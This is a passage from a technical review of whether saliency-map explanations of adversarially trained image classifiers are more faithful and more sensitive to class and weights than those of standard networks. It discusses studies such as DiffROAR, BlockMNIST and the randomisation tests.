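Nourelahi and colleagues used two more scores meant to measure faithfulness. Deletion blanks the highest-rated pixels first, 448 at a time, and records the network's probability for the class after each step. The score is the area under that curve, and smaller is better because the probability should fall early. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the pixels back in the same order, so a larger area is better.

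Robust networks did better on Deletion with all three groups of methods, and standard networks did better on Insertion with all three. The reason has little to do with the maps. Let $c$ be the network's probability for the class on the full image, and let $q(t)$ be the fraction of $c$ that the network gives after a share $t$ of the steps. Then

$$\text{area} = \int_0^1 c\,q(t)\,dt = c \int_0^1 q(t)\,dt$$

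The order of the pixels affects only the integral on the right. A less confident network has a smaller $c$, which shrinks both areas, improving its Deletion score and worsening its Insertion score. Robust networks are much less confident. On the photographs in the main comparison, average confidence was 0.56 for the robust ResNet-50 and 0.89 for the standard one.

Grad-CAM shows the effect well, because it localised objects almost equally well on both networks. Its Insertion score was 0.800 on the standard ResNet-50 and 0.466 on the robust one. Dividing each score by the network's average confidence gives 0.90 and 0.83, which removes most of the gap. For the input gradient, the same correction reverses the ranking. The raw scores of 0.585 and 0.500 favour the standard network, but the corrected scores of 0.66 and 0.89 favour the robust one, which agrees with the localisation results. Dividing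 one average by another is crude, and $q(t)$ also depends on how each network handles half-blank images. Still, the correction shows that raw scores are a poor way to compare two networks with different confidence.

Nourelahi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between a network's average confidence and its average Deletion score. Across all the maps, Insertion and Deletion scores had a correlation of 0.86. A good map should have a high Insertion score and a low Deletion score, so a map that looked good on one usually looked bad on the other. The researchers advise against using either score to compare networks whose confidence differs. Even when confidence is equal, both scores use the map for only one class.

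### Do the highlighted pixels matter?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, avoided the confidence problem by training new networks. Their test, DiffROAR, has four steps:

1. Compute the input gradient of the predicted class for every image, and rank the pixel values by the gradient's size.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$% of pixel values and sets the others to zero.
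3. Make another copy that keeps only the bottom $k$%.
4. Train a new network on each copy, and subtract the second one's test accuracy from the first one's.

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

Random rankings score zero on average. Standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet scored below zero when $k$ was less than about 40%, which means that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for telling the classes apart than the pixels with the smallest gradients. Robust networks scored above zero, and their scores increased with the perturbation budget. On three other architectures with $k$ at 20%, standard networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while networks trained with an L-infinity budget of 6/255 scored about 15.

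A simple fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers had positive scores even without adversarial training, though robust versions scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher at $k$ = 10%. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already reported that adversarial training made loss gradients quantitatively more meaningful but somewhat reduced test accuracy. Shah and colleagues found a larger gap between standard and robust networks, on more datasets and architectures.

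DiffROAR comes closer to testing faithfulness than the localisation scores do, but it measures whether the highlighted pixels help a *new* network. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is informative about the original network only if both learn the same features. A more important problem here is that an edge detector might also do well, because the outlines in a photograph often reveal what is in it. The study's baselines would not show this, because one used random rankings and the other used a linear model's ranking, which is the same for every image. A robust network's map could therefore become more like an edge drawing, and less dependent on the learned weights, without lowering its DiffROAR score. The test also cannot measure class sensitivity, because it uses only the predicted class.

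### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the evidence for the class was. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other holds a square patch with lines across it, which is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Blanking the patch left their predictions unchanged on almost every image, so their decisions depended on the digit. But the standard networks' input gradients highlighted both the digit and the patch, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted the digit and suppressed the patch. The results were the same with other pairs of digits and with all ten. The difference between standard and robust networks also appeared with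 five other explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation.

The researchers suspected feature leakage, their term for when one image's map also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. They tested this by always putting the digit at the top. The standard networks' gradients then highlighted only the digit.

An even simpler dataset shows the effect more clearly. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 and gives the class, and the other nine are zero. Shah and colleagues trained a wide network with one hidden layer on this data. After standard training, its gradients were equally large at all five possible signal positions, while adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 0.35 produced a network whose gradients clearly highlighted the position that held the signal. Both networks classified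 every test input correctly. Shah and colleagues also proved that, for an infinitely wide network of this type, some maximum-margin classifier has equally large gradients at every position where a signal could occur.

Whether the standard network's map is wrong depends on what one wants from it. The gradient measures how the score would respond to a change in the image, and drawing part of a digit over the patch could change the score. The map may therefore be an accurate measure of local sensitivity, but it is misleading about which part of this image produced the decision, which is what most people who look at a saliency map want to know. Shah and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss these counterfactual changes.

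BlockMNIST is better than the other tests at detecting a map that merely copies the picture. An edge detector would mark the lines in the patch as well as the digit, and the robust networks' maps didn't. To suppress the patch, a map must depend on something the network learned, so the robust maps can't have been completely insensitive to the weights. They may still have lost some sensitivity, since the researchers didn't measure how much the maps changed when the weights did. The test also can't detect a loss of class sensitivity, because the digit is the correct place to highlight whichever class is being explained, and ranking pixels by the size of the gradient removes the signs that could distinguish evidence for a 0 from evidence for a 1.

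### When the measures disagree

In *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022) applied seven standard metrics to Integrated Gradients maps. They tested two architectures on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Besides standard and adversarial training, they tried Jacobian regularisation, which penalises large gradients of the logits, and their own method, NsLoss, which penalises neurons whose activations change a lot when random noise is added to the image.

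Two of the metrics measure faithfulness, or whether the pixels a map rates highly are the ones whose removal changes the prediction most. Higher values are better.

| Training | PreResNet10, correlation | PreResNet10, estimate | VGG19, correlation | VGG19, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.02 | −0.22 | −0.021 | −0.176 |
| Adversarial | 0.15 | 0.42 | −0.031 | −0.222 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.000 | −0.133 |
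| NsLoss | 0.22 | 0.46 | −0.007 | −0.076 |

Moshe and colleagues conclude that explanations of robust networks are more stable, more faithful and less complex. The results for both architectures support the claims about stability and complexity. Adversarial training cut the maximum change in the explanation map under small changes to the image from 0.0233 to 0.0001 on PreResNet10 and from 0.635 to 0.060 on VGG19, and the maps became sparser on both. The faithfulness claim holds only for PreResNet10. On VGG19, adversarial training scored slightly worse than standard training on both faithfulness metrics, though all four correlations were so close to zero that the differences may not be meaningful.

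The two adversarially trained networks differed in both architecture and training strength, so the experiment can't show whether the stronger training or the architecture improved faithfulness. PreResNet10 was trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and its accuracy on clean images fell from 97% to 79%. VGG19 had half that budget and lost only about two percentage points. The experiment does show that sparse, stable maps can come with no gain in faithfulness. None of the seven metrics compares maps for different classes or different weights.

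### Features inside robust networks

The networks' internal features also provide evidence. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the layer just before the logits in ResNet-50 networks, some of them trained with an L2 budget. They picked one unit in this layer and repeatedly adjusted an image to increase the unit's activation. On standard networks, the result often looked like the starting image or contained abstract patterns. On robust networks, recognisable features appeared without the extra constraints that researchers usually need to get a readable picture. For a given unit, the same feature appeared from different starting images, including random noise, and was also present in the test photographs that activated the unit most strongly.

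In another experiment, Engstrom and colleagues adjusted one photograph until its activations in this layer matched those of a second photograph. With a standard network, the adjusted image could look almost unchanged and still match a completely different picture. With a robust network, it came to resemble the second photograph. Getting a close match required much larger changes than those allowed in adversarial training, so they argue that the effect extends beyond the small changes that training directly protects against.

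These experiments assess how recognisable the features are, and involve no saliency maps for classes. They do bear indirectly on class sensitivity, because a logit is a weighted sum of the units in this layer. If $R_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $W_{ci}$ is its weight for class $c$, then

$$\nabla S_c(x) = \sum_i W_{ci}\, \nabla R_i(x)$$

Every class map is therefore a mixture of the same unit gradients in different proportions. The maps for two classes can differ clearly on a given photograph if those gradients do, but they may look alike if the gradients all mostly trace the object, even though the units stand for different things. The pictures that Engstrom and colleagues produced by following the gradients for many steps are compatible with either case.

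## Do robust networks' explanations depend less on the class being explained?

The most direct test would be to train a standard and a robust network with the same architecture and data, compute each network's saliency maps for several classes on the same photograph, and check which network's maps are more alike across classes. Nobody appears to have published this test. Rebuffi and colleagues compared maps across classes in this way, but not on robust networks. The studies that compared standard and robust networks' maps explained only one class per image. No study seems to have measured both class sensitivity and weight sensitivity on such a pair of networks, either.

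A few studies measured something close to class sensitivity, and they mostly found that explanations for different classes overlap more in robust networks. Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Repeatedly adjusting an image along a robust network's gradient towards a chosen class makes recognisable features of that class appear, which couldn't happen if the gradient didn't depend on the class.

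### Class gradients in linearised networks

Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) made the closest measurement in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*. They took trained networks, removed the ReLUs and batch normalisation, and replaced max pooling with average pooling. The resulting networks are linear, so each logit's gradient is the same for every image. They computed this gradient for each class and took the signed cosine similarity between every pair.

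On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's classes fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. Cosines were close to +1 within each group and close to −1 between the groups. The standard network showed no pattern as clear as this. ResNet-18 networks trained with a budget of 8/255 gave similar results on STL-10, another ten-class photo dataset, and on subsets of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

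How class-sensitive such a network looks depends heavily on the scoring. Suppose the cosines were exactly +1 and −1. CIFAR-10 has four vehicle classes and six animal classes, which makes 21 pairs within the groups and 24 pairs between them. The average similarity would be

$$\frac{21 \cdot 1 + 24 \cdot (-1)}{45} \approx -0.07$$

which looks like excellent class sensitivity. But the maps for "cat" and "dog" would be identical. If the tester took absolute values first, all 45 similarities would be 1, and the map for "cat" would also be identical to the map for "truck".

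Removing a network's ReLUs produces a different network from the one that classified the images, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that its capacity is limited. They checked their result in two other ways. In the unmodified networks, they averaged the internal features of each class's images and found that the averages for related classes were closer together after adversarial training. They also trained two purely linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, which have no ReLUs to remove, and the adversarially trained one again grouped its classes.

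The second check does measure class sensitivity on a matched pair, because a linear classifier's class gradient is its input-gradient map. But both classifiers are very weak. The standard one classified 39.5% of clean images correctly and the robust one 29.2%. Under a 20-step PGD attack, those figures were 4.4% and 20.8%. Each classifier's maps are also the same for every photograph, so the check can't show how a deep network's maps respond to an image's content.

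### Features that several classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, looked at the layer just before the logits. For an image of class $i$, they multiplied each feature's activation by its weight for class $i$, which gives the feature's contribution to the correct logit. They averaged these contributions over the test images of the class to get a vector $A_i$, then added up the positive similarities between classes:

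$$\text{CAS} = \sum_{i \neq j} \max\big(\cos(A_i, A_j),\, 0\big)$$

CAS stands for Class Attribution Similarity. With ten classes, the sum has 90 terms, so its maximum is 90. The table gives the scores for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with accuracy under attack in brackets. "Best" is the point in training when that accuracy peaked.

| Point in training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 | Budget 16/255 |
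|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
| Best | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
| End of training | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

Wei and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to features such as wheels, which cars and trucks share. Wheels help the network rule out the eight other classes, so it learns them early. But they also raise the "truck" score on a picture of a car, so the network relies on them less as training lowers the loss further. Relying on them less hurts its accuracy on new images under attack. When the researchers trained on another network's probabilities instead of hard labels, the overlap shrank much less.

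Larger budgets gave less overlap, and continuing to train the same network cut the overlap by about half or more. These results don't fit a simple rule that more robust training means less class sensitivity. Two studies that used the same recipe but stopped training at different times could reach very different conclusions.

Wei and colleagues also report that standard networks scored far lower than adversarially trained ones. They say the adversarially trained networks generally score above 20, but only one entry in the table does, and the networks at the end of training scored about 9. The comparison is uneven because they used adversarially altered images for the robust networks and clean images for the standard ones. An attack on a cat picture pushes its features towards another class, which could increase the overlap on its own.

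CAS also changes the image and the class together. It compares cat pictures explained as "cat" with dog pictures explained as "dog", whereas a class-sensitivity test keeps the picture fixed and changes only the class. The study does include some Grad-CAM maps of single pictures. On one car, the best checkpoint's map covered the whole car, including the wheels, while the final checkpoint's map covered only the roof. But the researchers mapped only the correct class, so we can't check whether the best checkpoint's "car" and "truck" maps overlap more than the final checkpoint's, as one would expect.

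*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) tests explanations of whole classes. Its method combines crops from six images that the network does not assign to a target class and checks whether the network predicts that class for the result. This worked for 71.0% of classes on a standard ResNet-50, with an average target-class probability of 0.619, and for 42.9% on a robust one, with an average of 0.190. The difference may have little to do with the explanations, because robust networks tend to be less confident. The paper also points out that the procedure is a kind of adversarial attack, and robust networks are trained to resist those.

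### Steering an image towards a class

The evidence on the other side comes from experiments that change an image in many small steps, each using the gradient of a target class's score to raise that score. With a standard network, the result is usually a grainy version of the original picture. In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues showed that an adversarially trained network produces images that closely resemble the target class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, describe that result and show that it is not specific to adversarial training, because it also occurs with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its answers on many noisy copies of an image.

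*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses this property by training a classifier with PGD so that the classifier's gradients can guide images towards a class. It argues that a robust classifier's gradients resist arbitrary manipulation because the attack used in training depends on them. This argument applies to gradients of the loss, but not to anything added equally to all the logits, because that doesn't change the loss in either kind of training.

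Related work uses counterfactuals, which are inputs changed so that they get a different, chosen prediction. A counterfactual is plausible if it looks like a real member of the new class. Augustin and colleagues reported in 2020 that robust networks' counterfactuals show clearer class features, but they judged this by eye. Senthilkumar's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (2024), measured this quantitatively.

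The thesis trained one standard and three robust networks on MNIST, each with a single hidden layer of 128 units. In each of five runs, it generated counterfactuals of a chosen target digit from 100 test digits and measured their average SSIM-based distance from the 100 nearest real images of the target digit. One version of the search for counterfactuals stopped as soon as the network gave the target digit a probability above 0.5. The other continued until the gradient had almost vanished or 1,000 steps had passed.

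| Training | Accuracy under PGD attack | Distance, early stop | Distance, long search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| Robust, budget 0.05 | 6.2% | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| Robust, budget 0.1 | 29.8% | 0.411 | 0.236 |
| Robust, budget 0.3 | 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |

A smaller distance means a more plausible image. The most robust network's counterfactuals were only 6% closer to real digits than the standard network's with the early stop, but 43% closer after the long search. The network with the smallest budget already had most of the gain, although it classified only 6.2% of attacked images correctly.

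The thesis measured the distance to the target digit but not to the other nine, so some of the improvement could come from images that look more like handwriting in general rather than more like the target digit. The search also has a term that favours images the network scores as typical of the target class, and these may be more typical of digits overall. In one example, the robust network turned a 3 into a convincing 8, which suggests that the effect is at least partly specific to the class. Comparing the distance to the target digit with the distances to the others would show how much of the improvement is specific to the class.

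The results also don't fully carry over to other data. On a table of Californian house prices, robust networks' counterfactuals were more plausible with the early stop but less plausible after the long search.

Senthilkumar's supervisors later developed their own training method, described in *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026). It generates counterfactuals during training and penalises the network when the finished ones differ from real examples of the target class. It also uses the unfinished ones as adversarial examples. The method reduced implausibility by up to 90% and improved robustness. Because it trains directly for plausible counterfactuals, the 90% reduction is weak evidence of what adversarial training does alone.

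Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, use robust networks differently. They explain standard classifiers, and a robust network only supplies the measure of how different two pictures are. Their method works in three steps:

1. Find codes with which an image generator reproduces the original picture and a real picture of the target class.
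2. Fill in a path of intermediate pictures between the two, and adjust them so that the robust network's features change as smoothly as possible from one picture to the next.
3. Move the end of the path closer to the original while the standard classifier still assigns it to the target class.

For pictures $x_0, \dots, x_T$ along the path, the second step minimises

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\delta t} \,\lVert h_k(x_{i+1}) - h_k(x_i) \rVert^2$$

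where $h_k$ gives the robust network's activations in layer $k$, $w_k$ adjusts for the size of the layer and $\delta t = 1/T$. A path that minimises this is a geodesic, meaning a shortest route under the chosen measure of distance.

The method outperformed earlier ones on three image datasets. Zaher and colleagues found that paths based on less robust measures passed through ambiguous pictures, while their own paths kept the class coherent. Robust features therefore seem to track differences that people recognise, although a recognisable result is not surprising when the search starts from a real picture of the target class and uses a generator trained to make realistic images. The method never uses the robust network's logits, so it can't show whether the logits' gradients differ between classes.

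### Why both kinds of evidence can hold

A saliency map of an unmodified photograph shows how a score responds to small changes in that photograph. A synthesised image is the result of many successive changes, and two syntheses can start in similar directions but produce very different images.

*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) contains a simple example of this. To train a network whose gradients point towards the right class, the researchers needed a target gradient for every class of every image. They chose $r_c - x$, where $x$ is the image and $r_c$ is a representative picture of class $c$. For a given image, the $-x$ term is the same for every class, so a picture of a dog has the same dog subtracted whether the target class is cat or truck.

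Suppose that $x$, $r_a$ and $r_b$ are perpendicular vectors of equal length. The similarity of the two gradients is then

$$\cos(r_a - x,\; r_b - x) = \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert x \rVert \cdot \sqrt{2}\,\lVert x \rVert} = 0.5$$

so someone who looked at the two maps would see the dog's outline in both. But following each gradient to its end gives $r_a$ in one case and $r_b$ in the other, and these have a similarity of 0.

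In a real network, the gradient also changes from step to step. After the first few steps add a hint of the target class, the network computes the next gradient on the changed picture, which can strengthen the hint. Senthilkumar's results fit this account, because the advantage of robust training was small when the search stopped early and large when it continued.

However, an explanation of why a network called a photograph a dog concerns the original photograph, the starting point for synthesis. Even if the network can produce convincing synthetic cats and trucks, its "cat" and "truck" maps of the dog photograph may still be hard to tell apart.

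### Lost class information or a larger shared part?

If a robust network's logit maps were more alike, there would be two main possible causes. The part that all the logits share, which doesn't affect the predictions, could have grown, or the network could be using the same evidence for different classes. We can't tell which from similarity scores on logit gradients. In the table below, each of two logit gradients is the sum of a shared part and a perpendicular class-specific part of length 1.

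| Network | Length of shared part | Similarity of class-specific parts | Similarity of logit maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Larger shared part | 3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Same evidence for two related classes | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The second network has lost nothing that affects its decisions. The third network either really has trouble telling the two classes apart or relies on small differences between them.

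Two papers on standard networks show that identical maps needn't mean missing information. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), a method called layer-wise relevance propagation gave the same map for "zebra" and "African elephant" on a photograph of both animals. A contrastive version of the method marked only the zebra for "zebra", so the network could distinguish them all along. The *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes* (2025) points out that explaining the softmax probability $p_c$ instead of the logit gives a contrast of this kind automatically:

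$$\nabla p_c = p_c \Big( \nabla S_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla S_j \Big)$$

Anything common to all the logit gradients cancels in the brackets.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) applies a similar split to a robust network. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula and differentiating gives

$$\nabla S_c = \nabla \log p_c + \nabla \log \sum_j e^{S_j}$$

The last term is the same for every class, and one can interpret it as the direction that makes the image more typical of images in general. The paper maps the pixels with the largest values for each of the three terms in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. It uses these maps to show that the network relies on shape, but doesn't compare the maps of different classes.

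There are reasons to expect the shared term to be larger in robust networks. The direction that moderately robust networks' gradients resembled in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, towards more probable images, doesn't depend on a class. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit gradient can be seen as the gradient of an implicit model of what images of that class look like. Even a perfect model of this kind would have a shared part, because

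$$\nabla \log p(x \mid c) = \nabla \log p(c \mid x) + \nabla \log p(x)$$

So logit maps could become more alike because the network has learned more about what images look like, without losing information about the classes.

The picture's edges may also make maps for different classes alike. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compared the size of the gradient at each pixel with the strength of the edges there, and found a correlation, on logarithmic scales, of +0.56 for robust networks and −0.45 for standard ones. If two class maps each have a correlation of $r$ with the edges and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other is $r^2$, which is 0.31 for the robust networks and 0.20 for the standard ones. The minus sign disappears because two maps that both avoid edges are also alike. By this rough estimate, edges make maps only slightly more alike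 in robust networks than in standard ones. The estimate assumes that maps for other classes follow the edges as closely as the target class's map does, which the paper didn't measure.

Other results show that the class-specific part remains after robust training. Shah and colleagues found that their results also hold for gradients of the loss, in which the shared part cancels. The part of a robust network's gradient that affects its decisions must therefore highlight useful pixels. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that degrading the information spread across a robust network's logits quickly reduces its robustness, so the scores of the classes it doesn't predict carry information that its robustness depends on. *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples* (2020) found that visual attributes of objects could still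 distinguish the classes when the network was robust.

Only Bai and colleagues' cosines can directly separate the two explanations. If every class gradient contained the same large vector, all the cosines would be positive, but those between vehicles and animals were close to −1. The shared part must therefore be small in those linearised networks, and the similarity between "cat" and "dog" must come from evidence the two classes share. If full networks behave the same way, a robust network will look less class-sensitive than a standard one when a tester compares the explanations for its two most likely classes, which are often related. It could look more class-sensitive when the tester compares those for the most and least likely classes and keeps the signs.

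## Do robust networks' explanations depend less on the learned weights?

Only one study seems to have run the parameter randomisation test on robust networks, and its discussion does not compare them with standard ones. Most of the other evidence comes from comparing the saliency maps of separately trained networks. Two robust networks tend to have more similar maps than two standard networks do, although the weights differ in both pairs. This similarity may mean that robust networks' maps are less sensitive to the weights, but it could also mean that robust networks learn to use the same features.

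### What the randomisation test should show

If a robust network's map mostly reproduces the photograph, the photograph should still be visible in the map after random numbers replace the weights, as it is with gradient times input on standard networks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that making the classes compete for each pixel made gradient times input much more sensitive to randomisation.

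However, if the robust network's map is clean because of what the weights have learned, randomising them should turn it into noise. A standard network's input gradient already looks like noise, so the robust network's map should visibly change more. Lunk and colleagues' work supports this prediction for the input gradient. They attribute the sparsity of a robust network's gradient to a penalty that adversarial training implicitly applies, and random weights have not been through that training.

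The usual scores can detect the first outcome but can hardly confirm the second. Once every weight is random, nothing remains of the training, so a standard and a robust network with the same architecture become the same kind of random network. If $r$ is a map from such a network, the test compares

$$\mathrm{sim}(e_{\text{standard}}, r) \quad\text{with}\quad \mathrm{sim}(e_{\text{robust}}, r)$$

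where each $e$ is a map from before randomisation. If the standard map is mostly noise, its correlation with $r$ is already about 0. A robust network's clean dog that dissolved into speckle would also score about 0, the same as speckle replaced by different speckle. A correlation well above 0 would suggest that the robust map depends on the picture more than on the weights, but a correlation near 0 wouldn't show that it had changed more than the standard one.

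### The test on robust networks

*Structured Gradient based Interpretations via Norm Regularized Adversarial Training* ran the cascading version of the test on the input gradients of EfficientNet-B0 classifiers adversarially trained on ImageNette. As randomisation moved from the output layer towards the input, the SSIM between the new maps and the originals fell. Once all the weights were random, the maps looked blank, so the robust networks' input gradients were not just copies of the photograph.

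It is harder to say how much the maps depended on the learned weights. The maps from the fully randomised network looked blank because their values were all small. The study took gradients of class probabilities, and a random network's probabilities probably hardly vary with the image, which would explain the small values. Rescaling each map to its own range might have revealed noise instead.

Blank maps also distort SSIM, which is 1 in any patch where both maps are zero. Suppose a robust network's map is empty in 70% of patches and the randomised map is blank everywhere. Their average SSIM is at least 0.7, even though the original explanation is completely gone. A standard network's map with speckle in every patch could score close to 0 against the same blank map. Comparing SSIM curves could therefore make the robust network look less weight-sensitive just because its map is sparse.

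The same study found this effect in another experiment, where a sparsified version of SmoothGrad produced maps with high SSIM across two separately trained networks, even though the highest-rated pixels were in different places.

The researchers also adversarially trained a network on shuffled labels. It gave the same output for every image, so its input gradient was zero everywhere. The map had changed completely, but only because the network had learned nothing. In the label test of Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, the networks had fitted the shuffled labels, so the two results can't show which kind of network has the more weight-sensitive maps.

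### Maps from separately trained networks

*Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability* (Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues, 2024) has the largest comparison of separately trained networks. It covers three architectures (PreActResNet-18, ResNet-34 and GoogLeNet) trained on three ten-class photo collections (CIFAR-10, STL-10 and RIVAL-10). Each architecture had two standard versions, trained with different optimisers (Adam and stochastic gradient descent), and two robust versions, trained with different attacks (PGD and the one-step fast gradient sign method, FGSM).

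On CIFAR-10, both standard PreActResNet-18 networks classified more than 92% of clean images correctly but none under an FGSM attack. The robust networks classified 83% to 86% of clean images correctly and 45% to 51% under attack.

For each test image, Santos and colleagues computed the absolute input gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between different networks' maps:

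- The maps of the two robust versions were more alike than those of the two standard versions. This held for all six methods, with a few exceptions on individual architectures and datasets.
- Maps from a robust and a standard network were not strongly correlated.
- Robust networks with different architectures had more similar maps than standard networks with different architectures, except with Grad-CAM.

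The comparison within an architecture isn't quite fair, because the standard versions differed in their optimiser and the robust versions differed in their attack. On CIFAR-10, the two standard PreActResNet-18 networks also had different learning rates (0.2 and 0.005), while both robust ones used 0.2. The comparison across architectures is more convincing because the networks in each pair shared a training method.

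*Structured Gradient based Interpretations via Norm Regularized Adversarial Training* reports a similar result for networks with the same architecture. The researchers trained two networks from different random seeds and replaced 10% of the training images for one of them. Adversarial training made the two networks' maps considerably more alike, both in SSIM and in the overlap of the highest-rated pixels. Because the overlap rose too, sparsity alone can't explain the result.

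### Where the maps of standard networks diverge

Santos and colleagues also computed Integrated Gradients maps for hidden layers. In robust networks, the correlation between maps was high at the pixels and rose moderately in later layers. In standard networks, it was low at the pixels but rose steeply, and by the last block it was about as high as in robust networks. Late layers have coarse grids, so maps there can correlate because they highlight roughly the same part of the picture. Still, the result suggests that standard networks differ from robust ones mainly in how their early layers connect the evidence to individual pixels.

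The early layers also seem to matter for robustness. Santos and colleagues trained a six-layer CIFAR-10 network several times, each time penalising large weights in a single layer. Penalising the first layer gave 36.4% accuracy under an FGSM attack, while penalising any other layer gave between 11.3% and 18.2%.

The cascading randomisation test randomises the early layers last. If those layers make a robust network's map clean, the map could stay clean through most of the test and look insensitive to the weights. Randomising the layers from the input end instead would show whether this happens.

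### Foreground and background

Santos and colleagues also measured where importance fell in the maps. They outlined the objects in 1,200 STL-10 photographs, with equal numbers from each class and from each of three levels of network confidence. For each map, they divided the average importance of the object's pixels by that of the background pixels.

For every method except guided backpropagation, this ratio was higher for networks trained with PGD than for those trained with Adam. With Integrated Gradients, most of the difference came from lower background values. On the PGD networks, the ratio also rose with the network's confidence, and this was statistically significant for the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input.

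If the maps reflected the network's decisions, we would expect a link between them and its confidence. But networks may also be more confident about photographs with plain backgrounds, where even an edge detector would mark mostly the object.

Santos and colleagues acknowledge a possible conflict with *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, which found robust networks relatively more sensitive to the background than standard ones. They point out that the study gave no uncertainty estimates. Also, the study measured how noise affected predictions, while Santos and colleagues measured map values.

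### Noise and the saliency method's settings

Noise may explain part of the greater similarity between robust networks' maps. Suppose each map is a signal plus independent noise, and the signal makes up a share $\rho$ of each map's variance. The ordinary correlation between two such maps is then

$$\text{correlation of maps} = \rho \times \text{correlation of signals}$$

If the signals correlate at 0.8, clean maps with $\rho = 0.9$ correlate at 0.72, while noisy maps with $\rho = 0.2$ correlate at only 0.16. Two standard networks could therefore have very different maps even if they rely on evidence as similar as two robust networks do. Binder and colleagues raised the same problem for the randomisation test.

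*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) provides evidence that robust networks' maps are less affected by noise. It tested standard and robust versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly. Adding random noise to the photographs changed the robust networks' input gradients much less than the standard networks'. The paper also tested the effect of changing one setting of the saliency method while keeping the photograph and network fixed. The table shows the average SSIM between the resulting maps, so a higher score means the setting mattered less.

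| Method and setting | GoogLeNet, standard | GoogLeNet, robust | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, number of noisy copies | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Sliding patch, size changed by one pixel | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Sliding patch, large changes in size | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

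The sliding-patch method covers one square of the image at a time and records how the class probability changes. When the square's size changed a lot, the robust ResNet-50's maps varied more than the standard network's. LIME's gain appeared in SSIM but not consistently in the other two similarity measures. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because adversarial training protects against changes to individual pixels, whereas LIME and the sliding patch hide whole regions.

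These experiments didn't change any weights. A map that varies less with the method's settings may be a better measurement of the network, or it may just respond less to everything. The results for large patches count against the second possibility, at least for that method.

Bansal and colleagues also compared a standard ResNet-50's maps with the robust ResNet-50's input gradients. The average SSIM was 0.24 when both maps were input gradients. It rose by up to about 40% when SmoothGrad averaged the standard network's gradients over more noisy copies of each image, and reached 0.38 when guided backpropagation replaced the standard network's gradient. The researchers warn that cleaning up maps can make different networks look misleadingly alike. The SmoothGrad result could also mean that noise had hidden a real resemblance. The guided backpropagation result is weaker evidence of a real resemblance,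 because guided backpropagation maps hardly depend on the weights.

Noise probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because Santos and colleagues also found more similar guided backpropagation maps in robust networks, and this method produces maps with fairly little noise even on standard networks.

### Insensitive maps or shared features?

Any similarity that noise doesn't explain could arise in two ways. The maps may be insensitive to a network's learned weights, so that almost any robust network would give nearly the same map for a given photograph. Or the maps may reflect the weights accurately, and look alike because robust training leads different networks to rely on the same features.

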